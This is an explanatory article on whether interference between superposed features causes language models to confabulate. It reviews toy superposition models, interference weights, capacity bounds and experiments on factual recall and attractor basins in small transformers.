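# Does interference between superposed features cause language models to confabulate?

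## What confabulation, superposition and interference mean

Large language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, sometimes answer a factual question with a statement that is fluent, specific and false. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes a test from May 2025 in which three chatbots were asked for the title of the computer scientist Adam Tauman Kalai's doctoral dissertation. ChatGPT named a thesis on boosting, finished at Carnegie Mellon in 2002. DeepSeek named one on algebraic methods from Harvard in 2005, and Llama named one on games from MIT in 2007. All three got both the title and the year wrong. Newer models still produce such answers. *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper* (Illingworth, 2026) describes asking Claude in April 2026 to summarise Illingworth's own qualitative study of poetry workshops. Claude wrote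 that the study had proved that poetry boosts memory by 27%, but the study did not look at memory.

One suspected cause of confabulation is overlap in how a model stores information. The model appears to hold far more items than it has separate places for, so reading one item also picks up traces of the others. The question is whether those traces are ever strong enough to produce a false answer.

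### Confabulation and hallucination

Most people call these answers hallucinations. Vannacci (2026), in *Borrowing Carefully*, objects that this word places the error in perception, and prefers "confabulation". Neurologists use that term when patients fill a gap in memory with a false account and don't intend to deceive. *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) describes how confabulation can also be provoked by asking a person a question they cannot answer, which the person answers anyway. The dissertation question prompted the chatbots in much the same way. The US standards agency NIST chose "confabulation" for its 2024 profile of generative AI risks, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Latest NIST Guidance Identifies Generative AI Risks and Corresponding Mitigation Strategies* (2024). However, *Confabulation* (2024) notes that many technical papers use the two words interchangeably.

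Researchers who define "confabulation" more narrowly disagree about what it means. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* defines it as an answer that is wrong and arbitrary, meaning that the answer may change, even to the correct one, if the model is asked again with a different random seed. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, reserve the word for errors that no rewording, instruction or sampling setting corrects. A wrong answer that becomes correct when the model is asked again can therefore be a confabulation under the first definition but not the second. The broad sense, a fluent, specific and false answer that a model presents as fact, covers both kinds of error. "Hallucination" is broader still because it also includes text that contradicts a document the user supplied.

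### Features as directions

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token position, it keeps a vector (a long list of numbers) that researchers call the residual stream. Every layer reads from this vector and adds its output to it. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a score for each possible next token.

A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, such as being in French or being about the Golden Gate Bridge. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) treats each feature as a direction in the space of the model's activation vectors. When several features are active together, the vector is the sum of their directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) compares the directions to sliders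 and notes that a single phrase can move many of them at once. Treating every feature as a single direction is an approximation, because some quantities seem to lie along curves or to need several dimensions.

Facts can also be described as learned connections between directions. *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) gives an idealised example in which a model completes a sentence with the sport Michael Jordan plays. An attention head, a component that moves information between positions, copies the feature for "Michael" to the position of "Jordan". The two names together activate a feature for the person. The weights attached to that feature then add "basketball" to the residual stream at that position, and another head copies it to the end of the sentence.

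A space of 4,096 dimensions, a common width for a mid-sized model, can hold at most 4,096 directions at right angles to one another. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) points out that models can refer to many more place names than they have dimensions. They can do this if the directions are only nearly perpendicular, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension. Storing more features than there are dimensions is called superposition. It causes interference, which means that an active feature also registers faintly along every direction that overlaps its own.

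Interference usually does little harm, because any one text involves few of the features a model has stored, and a nonlinear step between layers can remove weak readings. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a minimal example in which two features share a single dimension and point in opposite directions. If one is active, the sign of the number identifies it. If both are active at equal strength, they cancel and neither can be detected. If each is active on one input in a hundred, independently of the other, both are active, and so can cancel, on only one input in ten thousand.

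*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) defines features as being in superposition only if their directions overlap and some decoder can still recover each one to a chosen accuracy. Under this definition, superposition alone does not explain errors. The claim that it causes confabulation also requires evidence that false answers come from the inputs on which the decoder fails.

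Researchers look for features using probes, sparse autoencoders and steering. A probe is a simple classifier trained to read a named property from a model's activations, the numbers inside it as it runs. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that learns to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, without researchers naming properties in advance. Those directions often match recognisable concepts, though an SAE may split one model feature into several. Steering means adding or removing a direction while the model runs and observing its behaviour. When Anthropic held the Golden Gate Bridge direction in Claude 3 Sonnet at ten times its normal maximum, the model described itself as the bridge.

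A successful probe shows that information is present, but only an intervention such as steering shows that the model uses it. A failed probe doesn't prove that the information is absent. In Shi and colleagues' one-dimensional example, the best linear probe never explains more than half of a feature's variance, however rarely the two features co-occur.

### The readout formula

The standard calculation reads an item by taking the inner product of the residual stream with the item's own direction. For vectors of length one, the inner product is the cosine of the angle between them: 1 if they coincide, 0 if they are perpendicular. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, write the reading for item *i* as

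rᵢ = ⟨vᵢ, vᵢ⟩ + Σ ⟨vᵢ, vⱼ⟩, with the sum running over the other items j.

The first term is the signal and the sum is the interference. Prieto and colleagues use a fuller version in which each term is multiplied by the strength of its item, so an item that is absent from the input contributes nothing. The interference therefore depends on how many items are active at once, which may be a tiny fraction of those stored. If item *i* is absent, the signal is zero and the whole reading is interference.

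Random directions of length one in 4,096 dimensions have cosines that average zero, with a typical size of 1/√4,096, or about 0.016. Because the signs vary, interference from different directions partly cancels, and the total noise grows with the square root of the number of active directions. *The Ball and the Box* (2026), a theoretical paper on computing with superposed features, derives a variance of about K/p for K active directions in p dimensions. Twenty other active directions therefore add noise of √(20/4,096), or about 0.07, to a signal of 1, and a thousand add about 0.49.

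A model also has to avoid false readings from absent items. Suppose it stores a million inactive items. The largest of a million random draws is a little under five standard deviations above the mean, so the highest false reading would be about 0.34 with twenty active competitors and 2.4 with a thousand. With twenty, the true item's reading is still clearly the highest, but with a thousand, many absent items have higher readings than the item the question is about.

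Shi and colleagues review a lower bound which implies that no arrangement of a million unit vectors in 4,096 dimensions has an average squared overlap noticeably below that of random vectors. But training can affect which pairs overlap, so that the overlap falls on features that seldom occur together.

So with a few dozen active items and full-strength signals, random overlap is too weak to cause many errors. For interference to explain confabulation, some other condition must hold. Very many items may be active during recall. Smith and colleagues caution that total interference depends on the number and strength of active competitors, which their overlap formula does not specify. Or the fact's signal may be weak because the fact was rare in the training data. At a fifth of full strength, it gives a reading of 0.2, which is below the largest false reading with twenty competitors. Or some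 competitor may be much closer to the fact than random overlap would produce. A single competitor at a cosine of 0.6 adds more interference than a thousand random ones typically add together.

The formula also assumes that the model reads each item along the same direction it used to write it. A trained network may instead read along a different direction that avoids the items that would interfere most. The angle between two stored items is then only indirect evidence of how much they interfere during reading.

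### Accidental and structural overlap

Two directions can overlap by accident or because their features are related. *Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) contrasts features for marine biology and abstract algebra with features for the days of the week. The two subjects rarely appear in the same text, so a model short of space can let their features share dimensions, which is accidental overlap. The overlap between the days is structural, because the days are related and the arrangement of their features records their order. This overlap would still be useful if the model had more space.

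Structural overlap often helps. In the models of Prieto and colleagues, "December" adds to the reading for "Christmas", which is usually right because the words tend to occur together. *Toy Models of Superposition* also describes small networks that place correlated features close together when they cannot keep them apart. This overlap can cause errors on an unusual input that contains "December" but not "Christmas".

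People often take evidence for one kind of overlap as evidence for the other. Suppose a model confuses two chemists of the same generation whose directions lie close together. Their similarity explains the confusion, and a model with unlimited room might place them just as close. Proof that the model stores more features than it has dimensions would not explain why it confused them. Comparing models of different widths could separate the explanations, because accidental overlap should shrink roughly as one over the square root of the number of dimensions, while structural overlap should largely remain. Accidental overlap should also bring unrelated material into wrong answers, whereas structural overlap should replace the truth with something closely related.

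### Three versions of the causal claim

*On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025) identifies superposition as a structural source of hallucination within its mathematical model, but describes the claim that real transformers behave this way as a hypothesis about architecture. "Interference causes confabulation" can mean at least three things, each of which needs different evidence.

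*Mixing at readout* is the most direct version. The model has stored the correct fact, but interference from overlapping facts obscures it when the model answers. Smith and colleagues use this version, in which a model recalls an item when the item's signal exceeds the interference floor. It implies that weakening the overlapping facts would let the model answer correctly.

*False recognition* concerns whether the model answers or declines. Models seem to have features that represent whether they know an entity, and in at least one deployed model these features suppress a default tendency to decline. An unfamiliar name whose direction overlaps with those of familiar names could activate these features by mistake. Interference would then explain why the model answered, even if the model had never stored the fact and the content of its answer had another cause.

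*Damage during learning* happens earlier, when training on one fact changes weights that also serve another. In the simplest linear memory, if an old fact has a cosine of 1/64 with a new one, storing the new fact at full strength makes the old one retrieve the new answer at 1/64 of its strength. At a cosine of 0.6, the old fact retrieves the new answer at more than half strength. *MoRFI* (2026) summarises work by Masip and colleagues that describes forgetting in related terms, as features losing capacity or having their readout disrupted. Unlike mixing at readout, this damage would persist even when no competitor is active as the question is asked.

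### Rival accounts

In the knowledge-gap account, the model never stored the fact and produces something plausible instead. Rewording the question or removing competitors could not then recover the right answer, whereas mixing at readout requires the answer to be stored. Failing to recover the answer is weaker evidence than recovering it, because one more rewording might always succeed. Kim and colleagues therefore treat their count of uncorrectable errors as an upper limit on inaccessible knowledge. False recognition is fully compatible with a knowledge gap.

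In a recall failure, the model has stored a fact but fails to retrieve it. Interference is one of several possible causes. For example, if no attention head carried "Michael" to the position of "Jordan", the model would fail to retrieve the sport even if no features overlapped. To show that interference caused the failure, an experimenter would have to weaken the competing directions without changing the mechanism that retrieves the fact, and see the correct answer return.

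Decoding, the step that picks a token from the model's scores, can select a wrong answer by chance even when the right one scores highest. Always taking the top-scoring token prevents these errors, but not those where interference has given a wrong answer the highest score.

Poor calibration means that a model states weakly supported answers as firmly as well-supported ones. Correcting it would change how the model expresses a wrong answer, or whether it gives one, but not which answer it ranks first. If interference caused the error, removing the competing feature should change which answer ranks first.

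Kalai and colleagues argue that language models confabulate because training rewards guessing more than saying "I don't know". Their argument does not depend on the transformer architecture, so it predicts confabulation even in a model with a separate dimension for every feature. It also predicts that changing the scoring rule should change how often a model confabulates, even if the overlap between its features stays the same.

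## Interference measured in small artificial networks

Nobody has a complete list of the features in a large language model, so it's hard to check whether the model reads any one of them correctly. Small artificial networks avoid this problem because the experimenter defines the features. Most of these experiments use a design from *Toy Models of Superposition*, in which Anthropic researchers trained networks to compress a long list of numbers into a short one and then rebuild the original.

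### The compression task

The input x is a list of n numbers, each giving the strength of one feature. Each feature is absent, with a strength of zero, with probability S (the sparsity). Otherwise its strength is a random number between 0 and 1. The network multiplies x by a matrix W to produce a hidden vector h of only m numbers, then uses the same matrix, transposed, to rebuild the input:

h = Wx

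x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Column i of W is the direction of feature i. The bias b is a constant that the network learns to add to each reading, and the ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Without these two additions, this would be the readout formula with each term multiplied by the strength of its feature. Training reduces the squared error, weighted by an importance Iᵢ that sets how much a mistake on feature i costs:

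L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

A version without the ReLU never uses superposition. With m dimensions, it stores the m most important features at right angles to each other and ignores the rest. The ReLU version does the same when features are usually present, but stores extra features as they become rarer. In a network with 20 features and five dimensions, where each feature was 0.7 times as important as the one before it, the least important features overlapped first, and the most important ones overlapped only when features were rarer still.

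Rarity matters because it changes the weights in the loss, which is a weighted sum of the errors on inputs with no active features, one, two and so on. When features are rare, inputs with one active feature carry more weight than those with several. On these inputs, the output for every other feature should be zero. Negative interference is harmless here because the ReLU sets negative values to zero. A negative bias can also remove small positive interference by pushing it below zero before the ReLU is applied.

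The trained directions formed regular shapes. To describe them, the paper calculates what fraction of a dimension each feature has to itself:

Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ(Ŵᵢ · Wⱼ)²

Here Ŵᵢ is Wᵢ rescaled to length one. A feature that shares its dimension with no other scores 1, and two features pointing in opposite directions score 1/2 each. In networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the scores clustered at a few values: 3/4 (tetrahedra), 2/3 (triangles), 1/2 (opposite pairs), 2/5 (pentagons) and 3/8 (square antiprisms, which have eight corners). Separate shapes lay at right angles, so each feature interfered only with the others in its own shape. Ivanov and colleagues later proved that features in this toy model must settle into such groups once they use up the available space.

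Researchers at DeepMind and OpenAI, among others, reproduced the basic results. Redwood Research found that the conditions for superposition depend heavily on which nonlinear function replaces the ReLU. The original paper says the geometric shapes that features form are much less likely than superposition itself to carry over to real models.

### Five features in two dimensions

When the network had to store five equally important features in two dimensions, with each active on 5% of inputs, their directions formed a regular pentagon. Label them A to E in order around it. Neighbours are 72° apart, with a cosine of 0.31, and the other pairs are 144° apart, with a cosine of −0.81. If the vectors have length one and the active features are at full strength, the readings before the bias and the ReLU are:

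| Active | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| A and B | 1.31 | 1.31 | −0.50 | −1.62 | −0.50 |
| A and C | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

With only A active, the ReLU removes the negative readings for C and D but leaves false readings of 0.31 for B and E. A bias of −0.45, combined with vectors of length 1.20, would remove those as well and keep A at 1. But it would also erase any feature active alone at a strength below 0.31. The trained networks fall between these two settings, with a slight negative bias and slightly longer vectors.

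When two neighbouring features are active, both read too high, but no absent feature appears. When A and C are active, however, B has the highest reading even though it is absent. With the stronger bias, A and C disappear and only B remains, at 0.45. The output then contains only a feature that was not in the input, which is the closest the toy model comes to confabulation.

The directions of A and C add up to exactly 0.62 times the direction of B, so the hidden vector is the same as if B had been active alone at a strength of 0.62. A better decoder could not fix this error, because it could not tell from the hidden vector which of the two inputs occurred.

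Such inputs are uncommon. If each feature is active 5% of the time, about one input in 93 contains exactly two active features that are not neighbours. At 1%, it is about one in 2,000. Even then, without a bias, the absent feature gets the highest reading only if the weaker active feature is more than 0.62 times as strong as the other. On average, these failures cause less error than leaving out three of the five features.

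An attacker can search for input changes that make interference add up. *Toy Models of Superposition* tested small changes to the input, a tenth of its average size, chosen to do the most damage. Vulnerability to these changes more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely followed the number of features per dimension. This is good evidence that interference can cause errors in the toy model. It is weaker evidence that interference causes errors on ordinary inputs, which are not chosen to make it add up.

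### Dropped features and noisy features

Making one feature in the pentagon rarer moves the others closer to it. If that feature becomes rare enough, it loses its direction, and the other four form two opposite pairs. The network can therefore fail on a feature either by storing it with interference, which corresponds to mixing at readout, or by not storing it at all, which corresponds to a knowledge gap.

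Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, trained networks on 10,000 equally frequent and equally important features, with 50 active on average. Narrow networks stored only some of the features, giving those directions of ordinary length and the rest lengths close to zero. Wider networks stored more, until every feature had a direction. The width needed to store every feature grows roughly as E log(n/E), where n is the number of features and E is the average number active. For these networks, that width is about 265 multiplied by a constant that is neither very large nor very small.

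Above the critical width, all the remaining error comes from features the network has stored, and the variance of the interference on each reading is roughly proportional to E/m, as it is for random directions. Below the critical width, both kinds of failure occur, because even the narrow networks stored more features than they had dimensions. Finding superposition in a network therefore isn't enough to tell which kind of failure produced a given error.

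### Interference weights

Overlap also affects how researchers read a model's weights. To find out how strongly one feature promotes another in a later layer, they can follow the first feature's direction through the weights in between and measure how much of it reaches the second. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, point out that some of these connections exist only because features share space. The pentagon has 25 connections between inputs and outputs. The task needs only five, one from each feature to itself, and the other 20 are interference weights.

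Olah and colleagues define interference in two ways. The first compares each connection with its ideal value in a version of the network without superposition, and treats the difference as interference. The second sets a connection to zero and checks whether the loss gets worse. If it doesn't, the connection wasn't useful and counts as interference. The definitions can give different results because a single connection may be partly useful and partly interference.

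Their first experiment stored 100 features in 20 dimensions, with each feature active 2% of the time. They trained the network twice from different random starts, stopping early each time, and plotted one copy's connections against the other's. The useful connections were clearly positive in both copies, but the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. Anthropic had seen a similar pattern in 2023 in the connections from features to output tokens in one-layer language models, which suggests that real models have interference weights too.

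Most interference weights in that first network were small, so a researcher could have discarded them by size. This did not work in a harder version, which stored 128 features in 16 dimensions and had to compute outputs that each depended on several inputs. Its useful connections and interference weights overlapped in size, as they had for one of the real model's features, which responded to base64, a way of writing data as text.

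A strong connection from a person's name to the wrong profession could therefore be a false association that the model learned, or a side effect of features sharing space. Testing every connection by removing it is impractical, because ten million features have a hundred trillion possible connections and each test requires measuring the loss again. Anthropic's method of tracing the features active on a single prompt largely avoids the problem, but it describes only that prompt.

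Olah and colleagues want to filter out interference weights because these reveal little about what the model learned in training. A study of confabulation would need to keep them, since they affect the output. Their note is informal, and they ask readers to treat its claims with low confidence.

### When overlap causes no error

The pentagon fails because two dimensions are too few for two active features out of five. With more dimensions, a decoder can recover the input exactly even though the directions still overlap. This is a standard result in compressed sensing, the study of how to reconstruct a signal from few measurements when most of its entries are zero. If at most k of n features are active, about k log(n/k) dimensions are enough. The decoder searches for the input with the smallest total strength that could have produced the hidden vector.

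Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, studied a decoder that must instead read each feature with a single inner product, as in the readout formula. They proved that the number of dimensions must then grow roughly as k² rather than k, and that the readings are still only approximately right. For a million features with 20 active, ignoring constant factors, the compressed-sensing formula gives about 220 dimensions, while their construction for simple readouts gives about 5,500. Adding a bias and a ReLU does not change the rate of growth, so the k² growth also applies to the toy model's readout.

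Keeping each overlap below a limit divided by k is enough to keep the total interference from k features below that limit. Random overlaps shrink with the square root of the number of dimensions, so making them k times smaller takes k² times as many dimensions. This guarantees accuracy for every combination of active features, even when all the interference has the same sign, although much of it cancels on a typical input.

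Garg and colleagues also distinguish the direction along which a network writes a feature from the direction along which it reads that feature. Suppose the network writes "cat" along (1, 0) and "happy" along (0.6, 0.8), which have a cosine similarity of 0.6. Reading "cat" along (1, −0.75) returns 1 for "cat" and 0 for "happy". Interference depends on the overlap between one feature's reading direction and another's writing direction. In an extreme construction, they make all the writing directions nearly identical and still read every feature accurately.

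That construction needs long vectors. If all reading and writing vectors have lengths close to one, accurate reading requires each feature's two vectors to point in nearly the same direction and different features to be nearly perpendicular. Whether the angles between representations predict errors therefore depends on how the model reads those representations.

It is not known how close language models come to the ideal decoder. Their many layers could do more than a single readout, but Garg and colleagues leave even two-layer decoders to future work. An error that a better decoder could correct from the same activations would be a recall failure.

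### When overlap helps

The experiments so far mostly used features that occur independently of one another, but words do not occur independently. *Toy Models of Superposition* tested correlated features and found that networks placed them close together or, when dimensions were very scarce, merged them into one direction, so that the features could no longer be distinguished.

Prieto and colleagues used the same kind of network on real text. Each input recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in a block of 20 lines or paragraphs from Wikipedia. The word "Beatles" was too rare to get a nearly separate direction, and the network barely reconstructed it when it was the only word in the input. In real passages, the network explained more than half of the word's variance, and the other words improved the reconstruction in 81% of the passages containing "Beatles". Much of the evidence for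 "Beatles" therefore came from words that tend to appear with it.

In the examples that Prieto and colleagues examined, the ReLU and a negative bias suppressed false positives when a passage contained related words but not "Beatles" itself. However, they note that interference matches the truth less closely when the correlations in new text differ from those in the training text. This could happen with a question about an unusual member of a familiar group, because the group's typical associations would support the wrong answer.

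Both a lack of space and weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, encourage this kind of overlap. Weight decay does so because a network that relies on correlated words can work with smaller weights. In networks with 200 dimensions, related words formed clear clusters. The clusters weakened at 800 dimensions but returned when the researchers added weight decay.

Structural overlap can also shrink as a network gets wider. The months, which overlapped in narrow networks, became almost perpendicular in wider ones, while the Roman numerals still overlapped at the same width. This makes it harder to separate accidental from structural overlap by comparing models of different widths. The comparison would at least need to keep weight decay the same and follow particular groups of features.

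### Overlap and model width

In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) varied the amount of superposition while keeping the data the same. They used ordinary weight decay to produce networks with little superposition. To produce networks with much more, they used a reversed version that pulls every feature's vector towards length one. Each network had to store 10,240 features in 8 to 1,024 dimensions.

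At the same width, the networks with more superposition had lower losses. They had more interference, but the others left out most features, which raised the loss more. So a model with less superposition would not necessarily make fewer mistakes, since it might have gaps in its knowledge instead of noisy readings.

With strong superposition, the loss fell roughly in proportion to 1/m, where m is the network's width. Liu and colleagues attribute this to geometry, because the average squared overlap between frequent features also falls as 1/m. Doubling the width halves the squared overlap and reduces the typical cosine between these features by about 29%. But the networks packed rare features into a small region where they overlapped heavily with one another, and in some cases this overlap barely shrank as the width grew.

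If facts in language models behave in the same way, errors on common facts should fall first as models get wider, and interference should remain a problem mainly for rare facts. But the knowledge-gap account also implies more errors on rare facts, because a model has fewer chances to learn them, so that pattern alone could not show which account is right.

Liu and colleagues then measured overlap in four families of real language models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia), the largest with about 70 billion parameters. They treated tokens as features and compared the rows of the output matrix, which has one row per token. The average squared overlap between rows roughly followed 1/m, where m is the model's width, though the data were too noisy to fit a line. The part of the models' prediction error that depends on width fell as m to the power −0.91 ± 0.04, close to the toy model's −1.

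The result supports the idea that accidental overlap shrinks in wider models, but it is limited evidence about confabulation. Wider models in these families also tend to have more layers, so the fall in error may have other causes. The output matrix contains directions for tokens, not for people or facts. An average over all pairs of tokens can also hide the few close competitors that matter most. If each of 50,000 tokens in a model with 4,096 dimensions had one partner at a cosine similarity of 0.6, that partner would interfere strongly whenever it was active, but the average squared overlap would rise by only about 3%.

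### From reconstruction to answers

These small networks reconstruct a list of features. They don't answer questions, so they can't choose between answers or decline to give one. Missing knowledge therefore looks different in them than in a language model. If a network has not stored a feature, its output for that feature is a constant close to the feature's average, which is near zero for a rare feature. A strong reading for an absent feature can therefore come only from interference.

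A knowledge gap, like interference, can lead a language model to give a fluent false answer. Separating the two causes requires a network that answers questions, and the simplest example is a one-layer transformer with too little capacity for its facts.

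## A one-layer transformer with too little room for its facts

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, trained a one-layer transformer on random facts about 4,096 subjects. Each fact links a subject and a relation to an answer, as "France" and "capital" lead to "Paris". For each relation, they randomly matched every subject with a different answer from a pool of 4,096 shared by all relations. They tried up to 16 relations, which gave 65,536 facts. Knowing some of these facts barely helps in guessing the others, so the network had to store each one.

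The network receives two tokens, the subject and the relation, and looks up an embedding vector for each. A single attention layer averages the two vectors. A multilayer perceptron (MLP), the feed-forward part of a transformer layer, processes the result, and the network outputs the highest-scoring answer.

### Answers stored in the subject's vector

Ravfogel and colleagues proved that for R relations and N subjects, embeddings with a number of dimensions of order R log N are enough to answer every question correctly. Their proof gives each answer a code, a list of +1s and −1s of length 6 log₂ N. A subject's vector is the codes of its R answers placed end to end, and a relation's vector contains only the relation's number, j. After attention has combined the two, the MLP computes

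output = Σₗ ( [cₗ − 2|l − j|]₊ − [−cₗ − 2|l − j|]₊ )

Here cₗ is the code in block l, and [ ]₊ is the ReLU. In the block for the requested relation, l equals j, so the MLP subtracts nothing and the code comes through intact. In every other block, it subtracts at least 2 from entries that are all +1 or −1. The results are negative, so the ReLU sets them to zero, leaving only the requested answer.

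Two codes in this construction can have a cosine similarity as high as 0.75 without causing an error, because the MLP returns one clean code at a time and a code always matches itself better than any other.

With 4,096 answers, each code has 72 entries, so 16 relations need 1,153 dimensions, including one for the relation's number. The trained networks answered every question correctly with only 128 dimensions and 99% of them with 64. They learned subject vectors that are approximately sums of the subject's answers, with a different linear map for each relation, rather than using separate blocks.

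Three experiments support this description. In the first, Ravfogel and colleagues fitted a linear map for each relation and used it to read answers from the vectors of subjects left out of the fitting. The maps worked almost perfectly whenever the network had enough dimensions. They then altered a subject's vector just enough to replace the answer for one relation. The network gave the new answer for that relation and mostly kept its old answers for the others.

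The last experiment tested whether the MLP stored facts. The researchers froze the trained network, invented a new set of random facts, and used the linear maps to calculate the vector each subject would need for them. Without further training, the network answered a substantial share of the new questions correctly. An MLP that had memorised the original facts would have scored no better than chance, so this one must have learned a general way of selecting the requested answer. The facts still take up space in the embedding table, but the MLP can be smaller because it doesn't have to store them.

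### Facts stored in the weights

An older account puts the facts in the weights. Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, give each token a fixed random vector, so that any two are nearly perpendicular. In its simplest form, the memory is a single matrix:

W = Σₓ u_f(x) eₓᵀ

Here eₓ is the vector of input x, and u_f(x) is the vector of its answer. Multiplying W by eₓ returns the right answer's vector plus a small amount of every other answer's vector, depending on how much that answer's input overlaps with x. With N pairs in d dimensions, this interference adds noise of about √N/d to each answer's score, while the right answer's signal is 1. For 4,096 pairs in 256 dimensions, the noise is 0.25 and the highest wrong score would typically be about 0.9, which is close enough to 1 that the memory would lose some facts.

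The number of pairs the matrix can hold therefore grows roughly as d², which is also its number of weights. Nichani and colleagues proved that a one-layer transformer of this kind can also store a number of facts roughly proportional to its number of weights, and that no design could do much better.

To compare the two accounts, Ravfogel and colleagues trained a second set of networks with the subjects' and answers' input embeddings frozen at random values, so these networks had to store the facts in their other weights. They needed 512 dimensions to learn 16 relations, while networks with learned embeddings needed 128. With eight relations and an MLP of fixed width, the number of dimensions needed grew with the logarithm of the number of subjects when the embeddings were learned, and roughly in proportion to it when they were frozen.

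A transformer that can use either method seems more likely to store facts in its embeddings. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) found this tendency even in experiments that ruled out the usual explanations for it.

### Errors below capacity

Ravfogel and colleagues next gave the network too few dimensions for its 65,536 facts and classified every error. If the answers in a subject's vector have to share dimensions, the MLP should return a mixture of them. They therefore expected many "gating failures", errors in which the network gives one of the subject's other answers. They also expected some confusion between neighbours, where the network gives the right relation's answer for one of the ten subjects with the closest vectors, or gives one of the ten answers closest to the correct one.

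| Embeddings | Dimensions | Accuracy | Wrong relation, right subject | Nearby subject | Nearby answer | Median rank of correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | 16 | 3% | 41% | 4.6% | 3.7% | 114 |
| Learned | 24 | 6% | 78% | 3.2% | 2.9% | 36 |
| Learned | 32 | 13% | 81% | 3.0% | 2.7% | 13 |
| Learned | 48 | 59% | 84% | 2.7% | 2.6% | 3 |
| Learned | 64 | 99% | 70% | 3.0% | 1.3% | 2 |
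| Frozen | 128 | 7% | 10% | 0.5% | 1.1% | 124 |
| Frozen | 256 | 55% | 39% | 0.5% | 1.1% | 7 |
| Random wrong answers | – | – | 0.37% | 0.24% | 0.24% | about 2,048 |

The error columns give shares of the errors, and the ranks cover only errors. At 24, 32 and 48 dimensions, 84–89% of errors belonged to one of the expected families, and nearly all of those were answers to the wrong relation. At 48 dimensions, the network gave 36% of the probability to the correct answer and 34% to the subject's other 15 answers combined. When the network was wrong, the correct answer typically ranked third out of 4,096. The network had stored a strong trace of the fact, but another answer outscored it, as the mixing-at-readout account predicts.

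Interference is strong in this model because a subject's vector always contains all 16 of its answers, whichever one is needed. In the toy networks of the previous section, two features interfered only if both happened to be active. The answers are random, so they have nothing in common except their subject, and their directions overlap only because there are too few dimensions to keep them separate.

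Networks with frozen embeddings made fewer of these errors than networks without them. When both were right about 7% of the time, the error rates were 10% with frozen embeddings and 78% without. When both were right a little over half the time, the rates were 39% and 84%. Even 39% is about a hundred times the chance rate.

The older account can explain that excess too. In its MLP version, the input is the sum of a subject vector and a relation vector, so the inputs for two facts about the same subject have a cosine of about 0.5. The inputs for two facts with the same relation overlap just as much, but each relation uses every answer exactly once, so this overlap raises the scores of all answers about equally. Both designs therefore predict some wrong-relation errors, though the embedding design predicts many more, so finding such errors in a model would be only weak evidence about how it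 stores facts.

The experiment deliberately varied the room available for facts, which few studies of confabulation do. However, the MLP was always four times as wide as the embeddings, so narrowing the embeddings also shrank the MLP, which selects the answer. An MLP that is too small could select the wrong answer even if the answers barely overlapped. This seems unlikely to be the whole explanation, because with eight relations an MLP with only 64 hidden units was enough once the embeddings were wide enough. A more direct test would remove the competing answers from a subject's vector after an error and check whether the model then answered correctly. Ravfogel and colleagues did not report doing this.

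### False answers with no stored fact

In *Attractor Geometry of Transformer Memory*, Liang, Miikkulainen and Fiete (2026) taught Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small language model, a random five-digit code for each of 1,600 made-up identifiers, from E000000 to E001599. They trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights, and left the original weights unchanged. Then they asked for the codes of identifiers outside the list, which the model had never learned. The model declined to answer without an adapter, but produced a five-digit code with one.

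Liang and colleagues explain this using attractor basins, which are regions of the model's possible internal states from which its successive steps lead to the same stored answer. Only learned identifiers have a basin. The output layer converts any state into token scores, so the model produces digits even for an identifier it hasn't learned.

To test this, they measured how far the model's final-layer state was from the centre of the nearest basin just before the first digit. The distance averaged 22 for 200 learned identifiers, and none exceeded 32. It averaged 133 for 100 unlearned ones, and none was below 104. The model's confidence was a poorer guide to whether it had learned an identifier, because the model put nearly all its probability on a single digit in about 13% of the false answers.

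Weakening the competitors or adding dimensions should bring back the right answer after mixing, but would not in basin absence, which is a knowledge gap. The rank of the correct answer can help tell the two causes apart. In the transformer with 48 dimensions, the correct answer typically ranked third out of 4,096. With one type of adapter, the correct first digit of an unlearned code ranked about fifth, as expected from guessing among nine possible digits.

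The model gets these answers wrong because it hasn't learned the facts, but interference could still affect which wrong answer it gives. In 9 of the 100 unlearned cases, the state moved towards the basin of an identifier with a similar name, such as E001050 when the question was about E002050, which resembles false recognition. In a separate analysis that followed the state through the whole answer, 31 of 60 unlearned identifiers ended up in another identifier's basin, and the model was more confident in those answers than in the other 29.

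When the model gave an unlearned identifier a code that belonged to a learned one, the code came from the nearest learned identifier only about 16% of the time, so capture by a neighbour does not explain most of the borrowed codes. Liang and colleagues attribute the rest to the output layer's general tendency to produce codes from training.

A shortage of room does not explain the borrowing well either. In a version of the experiment that trained every fact with the same wording, 31% of answers about unlearned identifiers exactly matched a learned code. Raising the adapter's rank eightfold, which gave it roughly eight times as many weights, increased that share to 80.5%. If a shortage of room caused the borrowing, more capacity should have reduced it. The distance measure also separated learned from unlearned identifiers only about as well as chance in this version. With 1,600 identifiers,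 it worked only after training with 53 different wordings.

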